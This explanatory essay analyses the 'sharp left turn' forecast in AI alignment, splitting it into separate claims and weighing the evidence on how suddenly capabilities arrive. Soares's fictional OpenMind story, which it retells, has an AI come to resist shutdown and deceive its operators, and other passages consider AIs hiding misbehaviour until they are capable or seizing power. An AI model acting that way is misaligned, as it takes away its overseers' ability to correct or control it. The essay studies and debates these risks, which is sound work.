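# The "sharp left turn": the claims inside an AI alignment term

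## What the phrase says and where it comes from

The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that a developer will at some point build an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose abilities spread quickly into many fields nobody trained it for, while the qualities that made it safe to use do not spread with them. In this forecast, the system does what its developers ask and lets them switch it off until its abilities spread. It can then do far more, but its developers can no longer rely on it to do either.

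Nate Soares coined the phrase in a June 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about the risks of AI for well over a decade. At the time, Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Both supporters and critics of the forecast use his term for it.

### The basic terms

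An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, regardless of what it aims at or what people use it for. A locksmith's skill is a capability in this sense, since he could use the same skill to let a customer into her flat or to burgle it.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. For example, a house-sitter does both by watering the plants as the owner asked and stopping when the owner calls to say the cactus is getting too much water. It is possible to do one without the other, since another house-sitter might want the best for the plants but ignore the call. AI safety researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible".

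Developers of present-day AI systems mostly train them rather than write rules for how they should behave. In training, developers run the system on an enormous number of examples or practice tasks and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs score better. The training distribution is the range of situations those examples cover and how often each kind comes up. If a learner driver has had all her lessons on dry suburban streets in July, those conditions are her training distribution.

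To generalise is to keep working in situations unlike those in training. Suppose the same driver drives in snow for the first time. Her steering and her eye for other traffic will probably carry over, but her feel for braking distances probably won't. Generalisation can be partial, so one skill may carry over to new conditions even if another learned in the same lessons doesn't.

Soares's forecast depends on skill generalising to new situations while obedience does not. For example, a teenager may drive well and keep to the speed limit while the instructor sits beside him. A year later, alone at night, he may drive better but ignore the limit. The example illustrates the forecast but is no evidence that AI systems will go the same way.

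### The post of June 2022

GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the original post with the date 15 June 2022. Soares also posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, and MIRI (2022) included it in a collection of that year's writings on alignment.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares complains that almost nobody is working on what he considers the hard parts of alignment. He attributes his pessimism to this neglect and denies that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. He compares it to mastering a scientific field, which people have done many times. He hopes the post will lead new researchers to work on the hard parts, and the one he singles out is that capabilities generalise better than alignment.

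Soares expects this to begin when a single team gets an AI that generalises so well, so far outside its training distribution, that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for the tasks it does best. It becomes able to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. Soares calls such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of AI that, according to *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), may surpass human capabilities at a wide range of important tasks. Soares expects the system's alignment to prove shallow at the same time, and he supports this with a comparison to human evolution.

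Soares has in mind something like an intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. People often misread the term as referring to recursive self-improvement, which appears in many older discussions of AI risk. In that process, an AI redesigns itself, and the improved version redesigns itself again. Soares counts this as one possible route to a sharp left turn, but not as what the term means. He points out that humans outstrip the other animals even though they cannot rebuild their own minds.

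The post's main illustration is a story about a fictional developer called OpenMind (evidently a blend of OpenAI and DeepMind). OpenMind trains various AI systems in video games and other simulated environments. Its staff find that they can describe an objective in English and, with simple training, get the system to pursue it. They conclude that the people at MIRI were worrying about nothing.

They also train the system to let certain characters in the games, designated as operators, remove it from play, as a stand-in for accepting shutdown. They stop it from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, a game about digging and building, so that it learns to keep its side effects small. They give it moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent in a given circumstance, and find that it learns to answer these correctly as well as it learns anything else. They conclude that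 alignment was easy and that they must have been lucky.

Then the system takes the sharp left turn. Its capabilities improve quickly outside the training distribution, and its alignment fails. In Soares's account, OpenMind had also trained the system out of a mistake in reasoning, the habit of persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely. That training carries over, but the training to accept shutdown does not. The system begins to want to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

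Both lessons came from the same developer, so Soares needs to explain why only one of them lasted. He argues that many kinds of training push a system towards the same effective ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those of its developers. The forecast depends on that argument. The story is not evidence for the forecast, because Soares invented it, including the ending, and another writer could give OpenMind a system that stays willing to shut down. The story does illustrate how the forecast would look from inside a company. OpenMind's staff tested for the right things, and on Soares's account they would have seen good results right up to the turn.

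The strawberry problem, which Soares takes from his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, clarifies what he thinks OpenMind would lose. The task is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes great capability. If the system does that and not some other impressive thing, its developers have succeeded in directing it. If it then stops, it is either corrigible or very well aligned with a delicate human sense of what doing nothing means. Soares regards direction and corrigibility as separate challenges. He places the sharp left turn slightly upstream of both, because a system that goes through it would by default escape its developers' direction and break the constraints meant to keep it corrigible.

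### How Soares presents the forecast

The phrase first appears in the body of the post at the end of an argument about whether one AI could take control of the future. In the exchange Soares reports, skeptics say that a larger body, such as a state, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could use it to prevent this. Soares answers by citing the rise of humans over other animals, and he lists the usual replies to that answer. He then breaks off the argument, remarking that failing to believe the hard problem exists is a surefire way to avoid tackling it.

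Soares introduces the phrase in the next sentence, which begins "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". It looks to him as though there will at some point be "some sort of 'sharp left turn'", when systems start to work really well in domains far beyond the environments of their training. He means domains that allow a system to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. Once capabilities generalise in this way, he thinks alignment will predictably fail to generalise with them.

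The remark about failing to believe is a poor substitute for the argument that Soares dropped, because a person who doubts that a problem exists may be avoiding it or may be right, and the remark doesn't help to tell which. He does argue for the forecast later in the same post, when he explains what happened at OpenMind. He grants that this explanation may not convince readers, that a fuller case would have to go through the counterarguments, and that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee trouble and adjust their training. He hopes readers will at least come away with a basic understanding of his position.

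He also says that he cut the text out of a longer piece with help from Rob Bensinger, who rearranged some parts and added wording to smooth it over. He was "not terribly happy with it" but thought it was better than nothing, so while travelling he had Bensinger post it.

Soares also presents the forecast as his own view. He introduces the central problem with "On my model" and the course of AI progress with "My guess". He adds in brackets that things start to get crazy at the turn "according to me", and that the far-reaching spread of capabilities is his prediction. But he uses much firmer language too, saying that alignment fails "predictably" and by default, so he was probably confident in the forecast even though he didn't present it as settled. Readers who meet the phrase in someone else's writing don't see these qualifications or his apology.

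### The same idea in Yudkowsky's list

The idea appeared at least ten days before the phrase. On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* (2022) on LessWrong, listing 43 reasons to expect that AGI will be lethal, and several of them contain parts of Soares's forecast. In item 21 of MIRI's copy, Yudkowsky states as "the central result" that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". To illustrate how capabilities spread, he says in item 8 that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue. In items 10 to 12 he argues that developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and then penalizing it, so the alignment it learns in safe conditions has to hold in drastically different, dangerous ones. In item 15 he calls fast capability gains likely and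 adds that they may break many of the conditions on which alignment depends at about the same time. Steven Byrnes, in his later review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, treats Soares's post as an elaboration of something Yudkowsky had also mentioned. Soares took an idea that runs through several items of the list, called it central, and gave it a story and a name. The appearance of both posts within ten days adds little to the credibility of either, because Soares and Yudkowsky were colleagues who had worked on the subject together for years.

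### Labels and forecasts

A label names something that people already agree exists, while a forecast says that something will happen and can be wrong. Meteorologists name a tropical storm after it has formed, so people may dispute where it is heading but not whether it exists. The statement that a major storm will hit Florida next September is a forecast. If somebody named that storm today, Floridians could use the name to discuss at length how to prepare, who would suffer most and which roads to close, without asking whether the storm is coming.

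"Sharp left turn" is a name of that sort. Soares's first use of it in the body of the post reads as a forecast, with the phrase in quotation marks and "some sort of" before it. A few paragraphs later, the OpenMind system takes "that sharp left turn", and Soares no longer puts the phrase in quotation marks. Four weeks after the post, on 12 July, Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, writes of "the sharp left turn that comes when your system slides into" general capabilities, and assesses other people's research plans by whether they deal with it. This was understandable shorthand for an idea in a recent post, but it dropped the words that had marked the idea as a forecast.

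Readers have also sometimes disagreed about what the name refers to. *Sharp Left Turn*, an admiring review of the 2022 post, complains that some people in the field read the post and took away only the observation that capabilities have generalised more than alignment. The review takes Soares to be describing particular training dynamics that could produce a system with general capabilities but without alignment, and allows that the post may have explained them badly. People can use the phrase for both an observation about existing systems and a prediction about future ones without noticing, though the two need different evidence.

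As a forecast, the sharp left turn is rather imprecise. Soares gives no date for it, no duration, and no measure of how far capabilities must spread before it has begun. He does respond to the objection that his claim can't be falsified. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and that seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn might too. He can't specify those thresholds, but hopes to know them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would convince him he was wrong, but he says it would then be too late for him to shift his attention to anything else.

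## The separate claims inside the phrase

Anyone who predicts a sharp left turn in Soares's sense makes at least four claims at once:

- The reach claim: an AI's capabilities will at some point generalise to many domains far from its training.
- The suddenness claim: this spread of capabilities will be abrupt.
- The lag claim: alignment which held before the spread will fail during it.
- The no-warning claim: good behaviour before the spread is little evidence about behaviour after it.

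The reach and suddenness claims are about capabilities, the lag claim is about alignment, and the no-warning claim is about how much developers can learn by watching a system beforehand. Soares tells them as a single story, which makes it easy to accept or reject them together.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose developers train an AI to write software and, without further training, it becomes good at chemistry in 2030, law in 2035 and military planning in 2041. The reach claim would be true of this system, but the suddenness claim would be false because the gains would be spread over eleven years, giving people time to adjust.

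The suddenness claim depends on the reach claim, because it describes how quickly abilities spread to new domains, but it can be true without the lag claim. A system that picked up chemistry, law and military planning in one week might still do what its developers asked and shut down when they told it to. The developers would have an alarming amount of power, and other people might reasonably object, but the AI would still be under their control.

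The lag claim doesn't require a sudden change either. The slower system might accept correction while it writes software and designs molecules, but resist correction by the time it plans military campaigns. Its alignment would then have failed as its capabilities spread over more than a decade.

The no-warning claim can be true even if the lag claim is false. An employer learns little about a job applicant's honesty by asking about it, because honest and dishonest applicants give the same answer, but the applicant she hires may still be honest. Similarly, an AI's good behaviour in tests might be poor evidence about its later behaviour, and the AI might still go on behaving well.

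Alignment could also fail after plenty of warning. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Adam Jermyn worries most about a world in which the first turn happens near human-level capabilities, because researchers would have had no chance to study deceptive systems experimentally. He suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage their alignment to fail, so that researchers can watch small turns before a large one. If this worked, the lag claim would be true but the no-warning claim would be false.

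The no-warning claim could be true even if the suddenness claim is false. Joseph Carlsmith gives a reason in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report on whether AI systems might permanently take power from people. An AI that understands why money or computers would be useful to it may also understand what happens if people catch it taking them. If it learns both at about the same time, AIs might misbehave openly only very briefly, or never, even if their capabilities grow gradually enough to leave time for things to go visibly wrong. Carlsmith offers this only as a possibility, and in the main text he finds it plausible that people will catch and correct weaker systems first.

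### Fast and discontinuous

The suddenness claim is ambiguous. Carlsmith separates a "fast" rise in AI capabilities, which takes little time, from a "discontinuous" one, which goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. A town that has doubled in size every year for a decade is growing fast but not discontinuously, because this year's population could have been predicted from the old figures. If a glacier that has advanced a metre a year then moves thirty metres in a year, the change is discontinuous, but the glacier is still slow.

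Fast progress and discontinuous progress call for different preparations. If AI capabilities rise fast but stay on trend, developers will have little time to fix problems once they appear, but they could have predicted the rise and started early. If capabilities break with the trend but take five years to do it, nobody will have prepared, but there will be time to catch up. Soares says that capabilities "leap forward" and "quickly improve", which suggests that he means at least speed. He probably means discontinuity too, because he compares the change to the way humans broke with the trends among other animals.

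### One system against everyone else

Soares also predicts that one AI could threaten the world almost alone. This claim doesn't concern whether alignment lasts, and none of the other four claims implies it. For example, capabilities could spread abruptly in dozens of about equally strong systems at several companies during the same year. Soares's example of humans outstripping the other animals doesn't settle the matter, if only because it involves a whole species rather than one individual.

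Carlsmith thinks a person can drop this claim and still have serious reasons to worry. He points out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. People could lose power in the same way to many AI systems that compete and bargain with one another. He calls the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems seek power against their developers' intentions and also run most of the world's science and industry.

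What people could do about a sharp left turn depends partly on whether one AI is far ahead of all the others. If so, nobody has a comparable system to use against it. With many systems of similar strength, people could use the well-behaved ones to detect and resist the others. The badly behaved ones might also get in one another's way, although Carlsmith notes that they might cooperate instead.

### What five definitions include

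Two months after Soares's post, DeepMind AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues tried to make the forecast more concrete by dividing it into three main claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The first is that capabilities will generalise to many domains. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that people will be unable to prevent the transition or keep the system aligned through it, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but can't make enough progress on alignment.

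They add two optional claims. The first is that capabilities in different domains will all generalise at the same time. The second is that this will happen in a discrete phase transition, an abrupt change like water turning to ice, rather than continuously. They say these claims increase the risk but aren't necessary to their version of the forecast, which therefore allows for a gradual sharp left turn.

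Krakovna also posted the text on her blog. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of *Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model*, that version opens by defining the turn as "a possible rapid increase" in capabilities that could stop alignment methods from working. This opening suggests that speed is part of the definition, but the list treats an abrupt jump as optional.

Krakovna and colleagues also change the lag claim slightly. Soares says that the system's alignment fails, so an AI that used to accept shutdown now resists it. Krakovna and colleagues say that the alignment techniques fail, because they suited earlier versions of the technology but don't suit the new one. An AI company could then have an old model that stays obedient and a new model that the same training fails to make obedient. That would be a serious problem, but it is different from losing control of a system that the company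 had already aligned.

AISafety.info's *What is the "sharp left turn"?*, an entry on an introductory website, adopts the same three main claims but treats speed as necessary. It says that capabilities would "quickly" generalise, and that people would fail to intervene only because the transition would happen too quickly for them to notice it or develop new techniques in time. Krakovna and colleagues had left open whether speed was necessary, since they allowed that people might not be paying attention, or might see the problem and be unable to solve it.

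The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, has a tag page called *Sharp Left Turn*. Its one-sentence definition describes a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains as it trains, while the alignment properties that held at earlier stages do not. The definition does not include a timescale.

Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), describes the turn by its cause, the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning. This is the ability to keep discovering things without new training data from outside. He gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics because they can produce ideas, judge which ones make sense and build on those. An AI that could do this in every field would go far beyond what people had taught it.

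Byrnes expects the transition to this kind of AI to be "more gradual than literally a single run" of training and mentions a couple of years as a possibility, though other researchers dispute whether it could happen more or less overnight. Byrnes also worries that such an AI would come to want things its developers never anticipated, and he doubts that testing it beforehand could give them much confidence. He argues that both problems are likely results of autonomous learning, but he doesn't include them in his definition of the turn.

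| Definition | Reach | Suddenness | Lag | No-warning | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in footnotes | One AI could threaten the world almost alone |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Yes | Optional | Yes, for techniques | No | People can't prevent the transition or align the AI through it |
| *Sharp Left Turn* (tag page) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| AISafety.info | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The transition is too quick for people to respond |
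| Byrnes | Yes | No | Argued separately | Argued separately | Open-ended autonomous learning drives the spread |

Only the reach claim appears in all five definitions. The no-warning claim appears only in Soares's footnotes, where he says he expects AI systems before the turn to do better on measures of alignment and so create "a false sense of security". When he restates his position near the end of the post, he leaves out speed. He says that capabilities generalise further than alignment once they start to generalise really well, which is much closer to the tag page than to his story about OpenMind.

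People who learned the phrase from different places may therefore disagree about what counts against it. If researchers showed convincingly that AI capabilities will spread smoothly over the next twenty years, someone who had read AISafety.info should conclude that the sharp left turn won't happen, but someone who had read the tag page could accept the finding and still expect one.

### An example with invented probabilities

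Some made-up numbers, not meant as estimates, help show how much depends on this. Suppose a reader, Maria, gives the reach claim a probability of 0.8. If capabilities do spread that far, she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that they will do so suddenly rather than gradually. She puts the chance of lag at 0.6 if the spread is sudden and 0.4 if it is gradual, because a slower spread would give developers more time to fix problems.

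Maria's probability for reach, suddenness and lag together is:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.192

Her probability for reach and lag with a gradual spread happens to be the same:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192

She therefore gives a probability of about 0.19 to all three claims together, and about 0.38 to reach with lag at any speed. If a friend asks her how likely a sharp left turn is, she could honestly give either number, depending on which definition the friend means.

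Suppose that her brother Tom agrees with her about everything except suddenness, which he considers impossible. He therefore gives the forecast with all three claims a probability of zero. But he still thinks there is a 0.8 chance that capabilities will spread far, and a 0.4 chance that alignment will fail if they spread gradually. This makes his probability of reach with lag 0.32, compared with her 0.38. If Tom says he doesn't believe in the sharp left turn, his family may well conclude that he isn't worried about AI, even though he thinks there is almost a one in three chance that developers will lose the alignment they had.

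Tom has some grounds for more hope than this figure suggests. Reach with lag isn't yet a catastrophe, and a gradual spread gives people longer to notice a problem and respond. But they may not use the time well. Byrnes, who comes closest to Tom's position among those whose definitions are in the table, has a "cynical expectation" that they will squander it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects generally to calculations of this kind, warning against the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. With enough stages, this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen.

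The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had thought, and so more likely to pass the remaining two.

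The entry describes several mistakes that can make the final number too low. People may multiply the standalone probability of each stage instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know this may underestimate how much they would change their minds if those stages happened. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to avoid probabilities close to one, so each additional stage lowers the answer, which gives a skeptic who wants a low answer a motive to add more stages.

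The claims inside the sharp left turn are linked, and ignoring the links would distort Maria's answer. On her numbers, the overall probability of a sudden spread is 0.32, and the overall probability of lag is 0.384 if lag can only happen during such a spread. If she multiplied these by 0.8 for reach, as if the three claims were independent, she would get about 0.10, which is about half the correct figure of 0.19.

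But Maria didn't do that. Her 0.4 for suddenness is conditional on reach, and her figures for lag are conditional on a spread of one kind or the other. She also counted both routes to lag, the sudden and the gradual, in her total of 0.38. Multiplying conditional probabilities this way is ordinary probability theory, not a fallacy.

Jeff Kaufman defends his own estimate in much the same way in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work (that future doctors could revive people who had themselves frozen) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and wonders whether Yudkowsky missed this because it was in a footnote. He also defends the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers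 will get through each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final number directly.

Kaufman concedes one of Yudkowsky's points, that it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps happen and to take in the surprise fully, and he accepts this as a reason to trust such estimates less. The same difficulty applies to Maria. She might doubt suddenness mainly because she doubts Soares's whole picture of how intelligence works. If capabilities then did spread suddenly, she should take that picture more seriously, including the part about alignment failing. Perhaps her probability of lag given a sudden spread should be 0.9 instead of 0.6, which would raise the forecast with all three claims from 0.19 to about 0.29.

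So conditional probabilities answer the objection only if people choose them well, and it would be unwise to rely much on the exact figures. But whatever the figures, reach, suddenness and lag together can't be more likely than reach and lag at any speed, because every future with all three also has those two. With the 0.9, the probability of reach and lag at any speed also rises, to 0.48.

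## Whether capabilities arrive suddenly

Maria's 0.4 for a sudden spread depends on what she means by "sudden". People who call the left turn "sharp" can mean at least four things, and a girl learning French can illustrate each of them:

- A jump in level: on Monday she can order a coffee, and on Tuesday she can read Proust.
- A rise in rate: she learned ten words a week at school, then moves to Lyon and learns a hundred a week.
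- A change too quick for people to respond: she outgrows each textbook before her school can order the next one.
- A change of kind: she starts teaching herself from French novels and no longer needs the school, however long it took her to get that far.

Any of these can happen without the others. The move to Lyon would change how fast her vocabulary grows, but wouldn't make it jump. A school with a slow enough supplier could fall behind a pupil who learns at a steady pace, so whether a change is too quick depends partly on how quickly people can respond.

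### What each author means by "sharp"

Soares uses the word in several of these ways. His "leap forward" suggests a jump in level. When he says that humans "sharply kinked" the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity among animals, he is describing a rise in rate, since a kink changes a curve's slope. The dangerously general intelligence in his footnote is a change in kind, and he doesn't say there how fast it happens. He probably expects all three together, but evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

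Quintin Pope, a critic of the forecast, mostly discusses a rise in the rate of progress. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that larger models and better algorithms improve AI capabilities continuously. He thinks humans had a huge unused reserve of learning that was released all at once when culture took off, and that AI developers have no such reserve. He still considers a fast rise possible, for example if AIs come to do most AI research, but expects it to be less abrupt than the human one.

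AISafety.info means a change too quick for people to respond, while Krakovna and her colleagues leave the speed open.

The main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't need a sudden change in any of these senses. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, answers "Probably" and says an AI is decently likely to improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But it adds that the book's argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. In that argument, speed matters mainly as a reason to act soon.

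### The exchange about "overnight"

Byrnes means a change in kind, but a commenter on his review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, wrote that the phrase brings to mind "something getting out of control overnight", and gave reasons to expect slower progress. One was an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. On that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as much computing power, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much. The commenter argued that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one will probably work on the next, and developers can fix what they missed.

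Byrnes first took this to mean that no turn would ever happen because none had happened yet, a paraphrase he admitted was uncharitable. The commenter replied that the point was only about speed. Byrnes then explained that he wasn't talking about computing power. Over 100,000 years, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and without anyone giving them new training data. Language models, he said, improve because people keep making them bigger and giving them new training data. The turn he meant comes when AIs can improve without that help, and it "doesn't have to happen overnight".

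The commenter reread Byrnes's suggestion that the transition might take a couple of years, basically agreed with it, and concluded that the two didn't disagree much. Both would probably bet against an overnight change, and both are frightened by the prospect of AIs that learn without limit on their own.

Byrnes and the commenter still disagreed about how useful a slower transition would be. The commenter would be surprised if a left turn appeared without warning during continuous progress. Byrnes thinks people can't settle the matter by observing models that don't yet learn in this way, and he expects people to waste the time they get. It took them several long comments to find that they disagreed about lag and warning, because the word "sharp" had suggested a disagreement about speed.

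### Smooth progress that looks abrupt

Even people who agree on a meaning can disagree about whether a change was sudden, because steady progress on one measure can look abrupt on another. Suppose an AI has to move a company's accounts to new software. The job takes 50 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of one another, it completes the job with probability *p*⁵⁰:

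| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

Now suppose reliability rises by one percentage point a year, starting at 0.90. After five years, the AI completes the job 8% of the time, and an owner who tries it every January has probably seen it fail every time. Four years later, it succeeds 61% of the time. The owner would reasonably say the ability had arrived suddenly, though the AI's reliability rose by the same amount every year. Anyone who had measured reliability on the individual steps could have predicted the change years ahead.

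The example is simplified, since real systems sometimes notice their mistakes and repair them. A test that records only a pass or a fail can produce an even sharper change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a score *z* that rises with the size *s* of a model:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

If an AI system's score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) rises smoothly with the system's size, but the benchmark reports only 1 for scores above a pass mark and 0 otherwise, the reported result will jump from 0 to 1 at a single size.

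### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued at length about this question in language models. In June 2022, the month of Soares's post, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when the score jumped well above chance. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion.

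They also gave an example of experts failing to foresee such a jump. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the major architectural changes those developers had suggested.

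Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring might create the jumps. A test that gives credit only for exactly correct answers could hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, a finer measure showed small models improving even while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. But they called the explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model picks a category instead of writing a long answer that must be exactly right.

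Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), put much more weight on the scoring. They argued that for a given task, model family and fixed set of outputs, emergent abilities appear because of the metric the researcher chooses. As the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) explains in slides on the paper, the underlying quantity is the probability that the model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right. If an answer has several tokens and all of them must be right, the model's success rate follows the same kind of curve as the accounting job. A metric that gives partial credit can show a gradual rise instead of a jump.

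Later experiments found jumps that remained after researchers changed the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions at various points in training. The researchers scored whether a model chose the right answer and the probability it gave that answer. Both scores began to improve only after the model's error at predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

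*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and varied the random seed, which determines chance details of training. The results clustered in two groups, even when the paper replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. So two models of the same size can differ sharply in an ability by chance.

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others. This seems right, and it means that some abilities do jump in level. But it only weakly supports the suddenness claim, because most of these jumps are in single tasks, whereas Soares predicts mastery of many fields. Researchers also plotted the jumps against model size or training progress rather than calendar time, so the plots don't show how long people had to prepare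 for the larger models.

### Thresholds that matter in practice

A jump can matter even if it comes from the choice of metric. A company owner who needs finished accounts, for example, has no use for partly finished ones. The post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* applies this point to danger. It argues that people should ask whether an AI can outwit them, and that the answer could change quickly even if the AI's intelligence rises slowly.

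The post borrows a chess example from Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic. Chess programs have improved by about 50 points a year for 40 years on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%. These figures don't quite fit together, because under the standard Elo formula, going from a 90% to a 10% expected score takes a change of about 760 points, or fifteen years at 50 points a year. Whether it took ten years or fifteen, steady progress reversed the outcome well within a grandmaster's career.

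Crossing a threshold can also change what a system does next. The If Anyone Builds It website compares AI to nuclear fission, in which each generation of neutrons produces another. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 1% smaller than the one before, fewer than one neutron is left after 1,000 generations, but if each generation is 1% larger, there are about 21 million. A small, smooth change in the uranium is therefore enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

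A runaway reaction is driven by its own results, unlike the owner's accounting AI. An AI that improved its successors might work the same way, but the comparison can't show that AI has such a threshold. According to the website, nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are; better long-term memory might be what is missing, or progress might require a new architecture and a decade of research.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

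The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The post on gradual progress uses the same two models as an example of sudden change, arguing that AI coding went from somewhat useful to revolutionary in the nine months between them. By METR's figures, the horizon doubled about every sixteen weeks in that period, no faster than the trend since 2024.

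METR's data provides better evidence that progress has sped up. Time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The faster pace multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, and the slower one by less than 4. The 89-day figure may be too short, since *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected the method and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, which would still mean an eightfold increase each year.

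METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a later model had jumped far ahead, these tasks might not have been long enough to show it.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, not just METR's tasks, into its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It has kept roughly that pace, rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), or about 16 points a year.

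The index's rate of growth therefore rose once, in 2024, and its level has not jumped since. Because the index combines many tests, a jump in one field might not show in the total. But Soares predicts a sudden advance in most fields at once, which should show, so the lack of a jump is fairly good evidence that no such advance had happened by September 2026. It is weaker evidence about the future, since Soares expects the turn only when an AI becomes general enough.

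Progress on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training, looks much more abrupt. A revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 as 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

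These scores are broadly comparable because the foundation tested the models in its own standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and passes on a model's moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in another harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Changing the harness alone added 37 points.

The rise to 62.7% took about six months, during which Epoch's index would have gained only about eight points at its usual pace. This contrast resembles the one between the owner's test and the reliability of single steps, although the scores alone can't show that the cause is the same. Anyone who had planned in March around AIs that fail at unfamiliar puzzles had half a year to change the plan, which is plenty of time to withdraw a product and perhaps enough to write new safety tests, but few legislatures pass a law that quickly.

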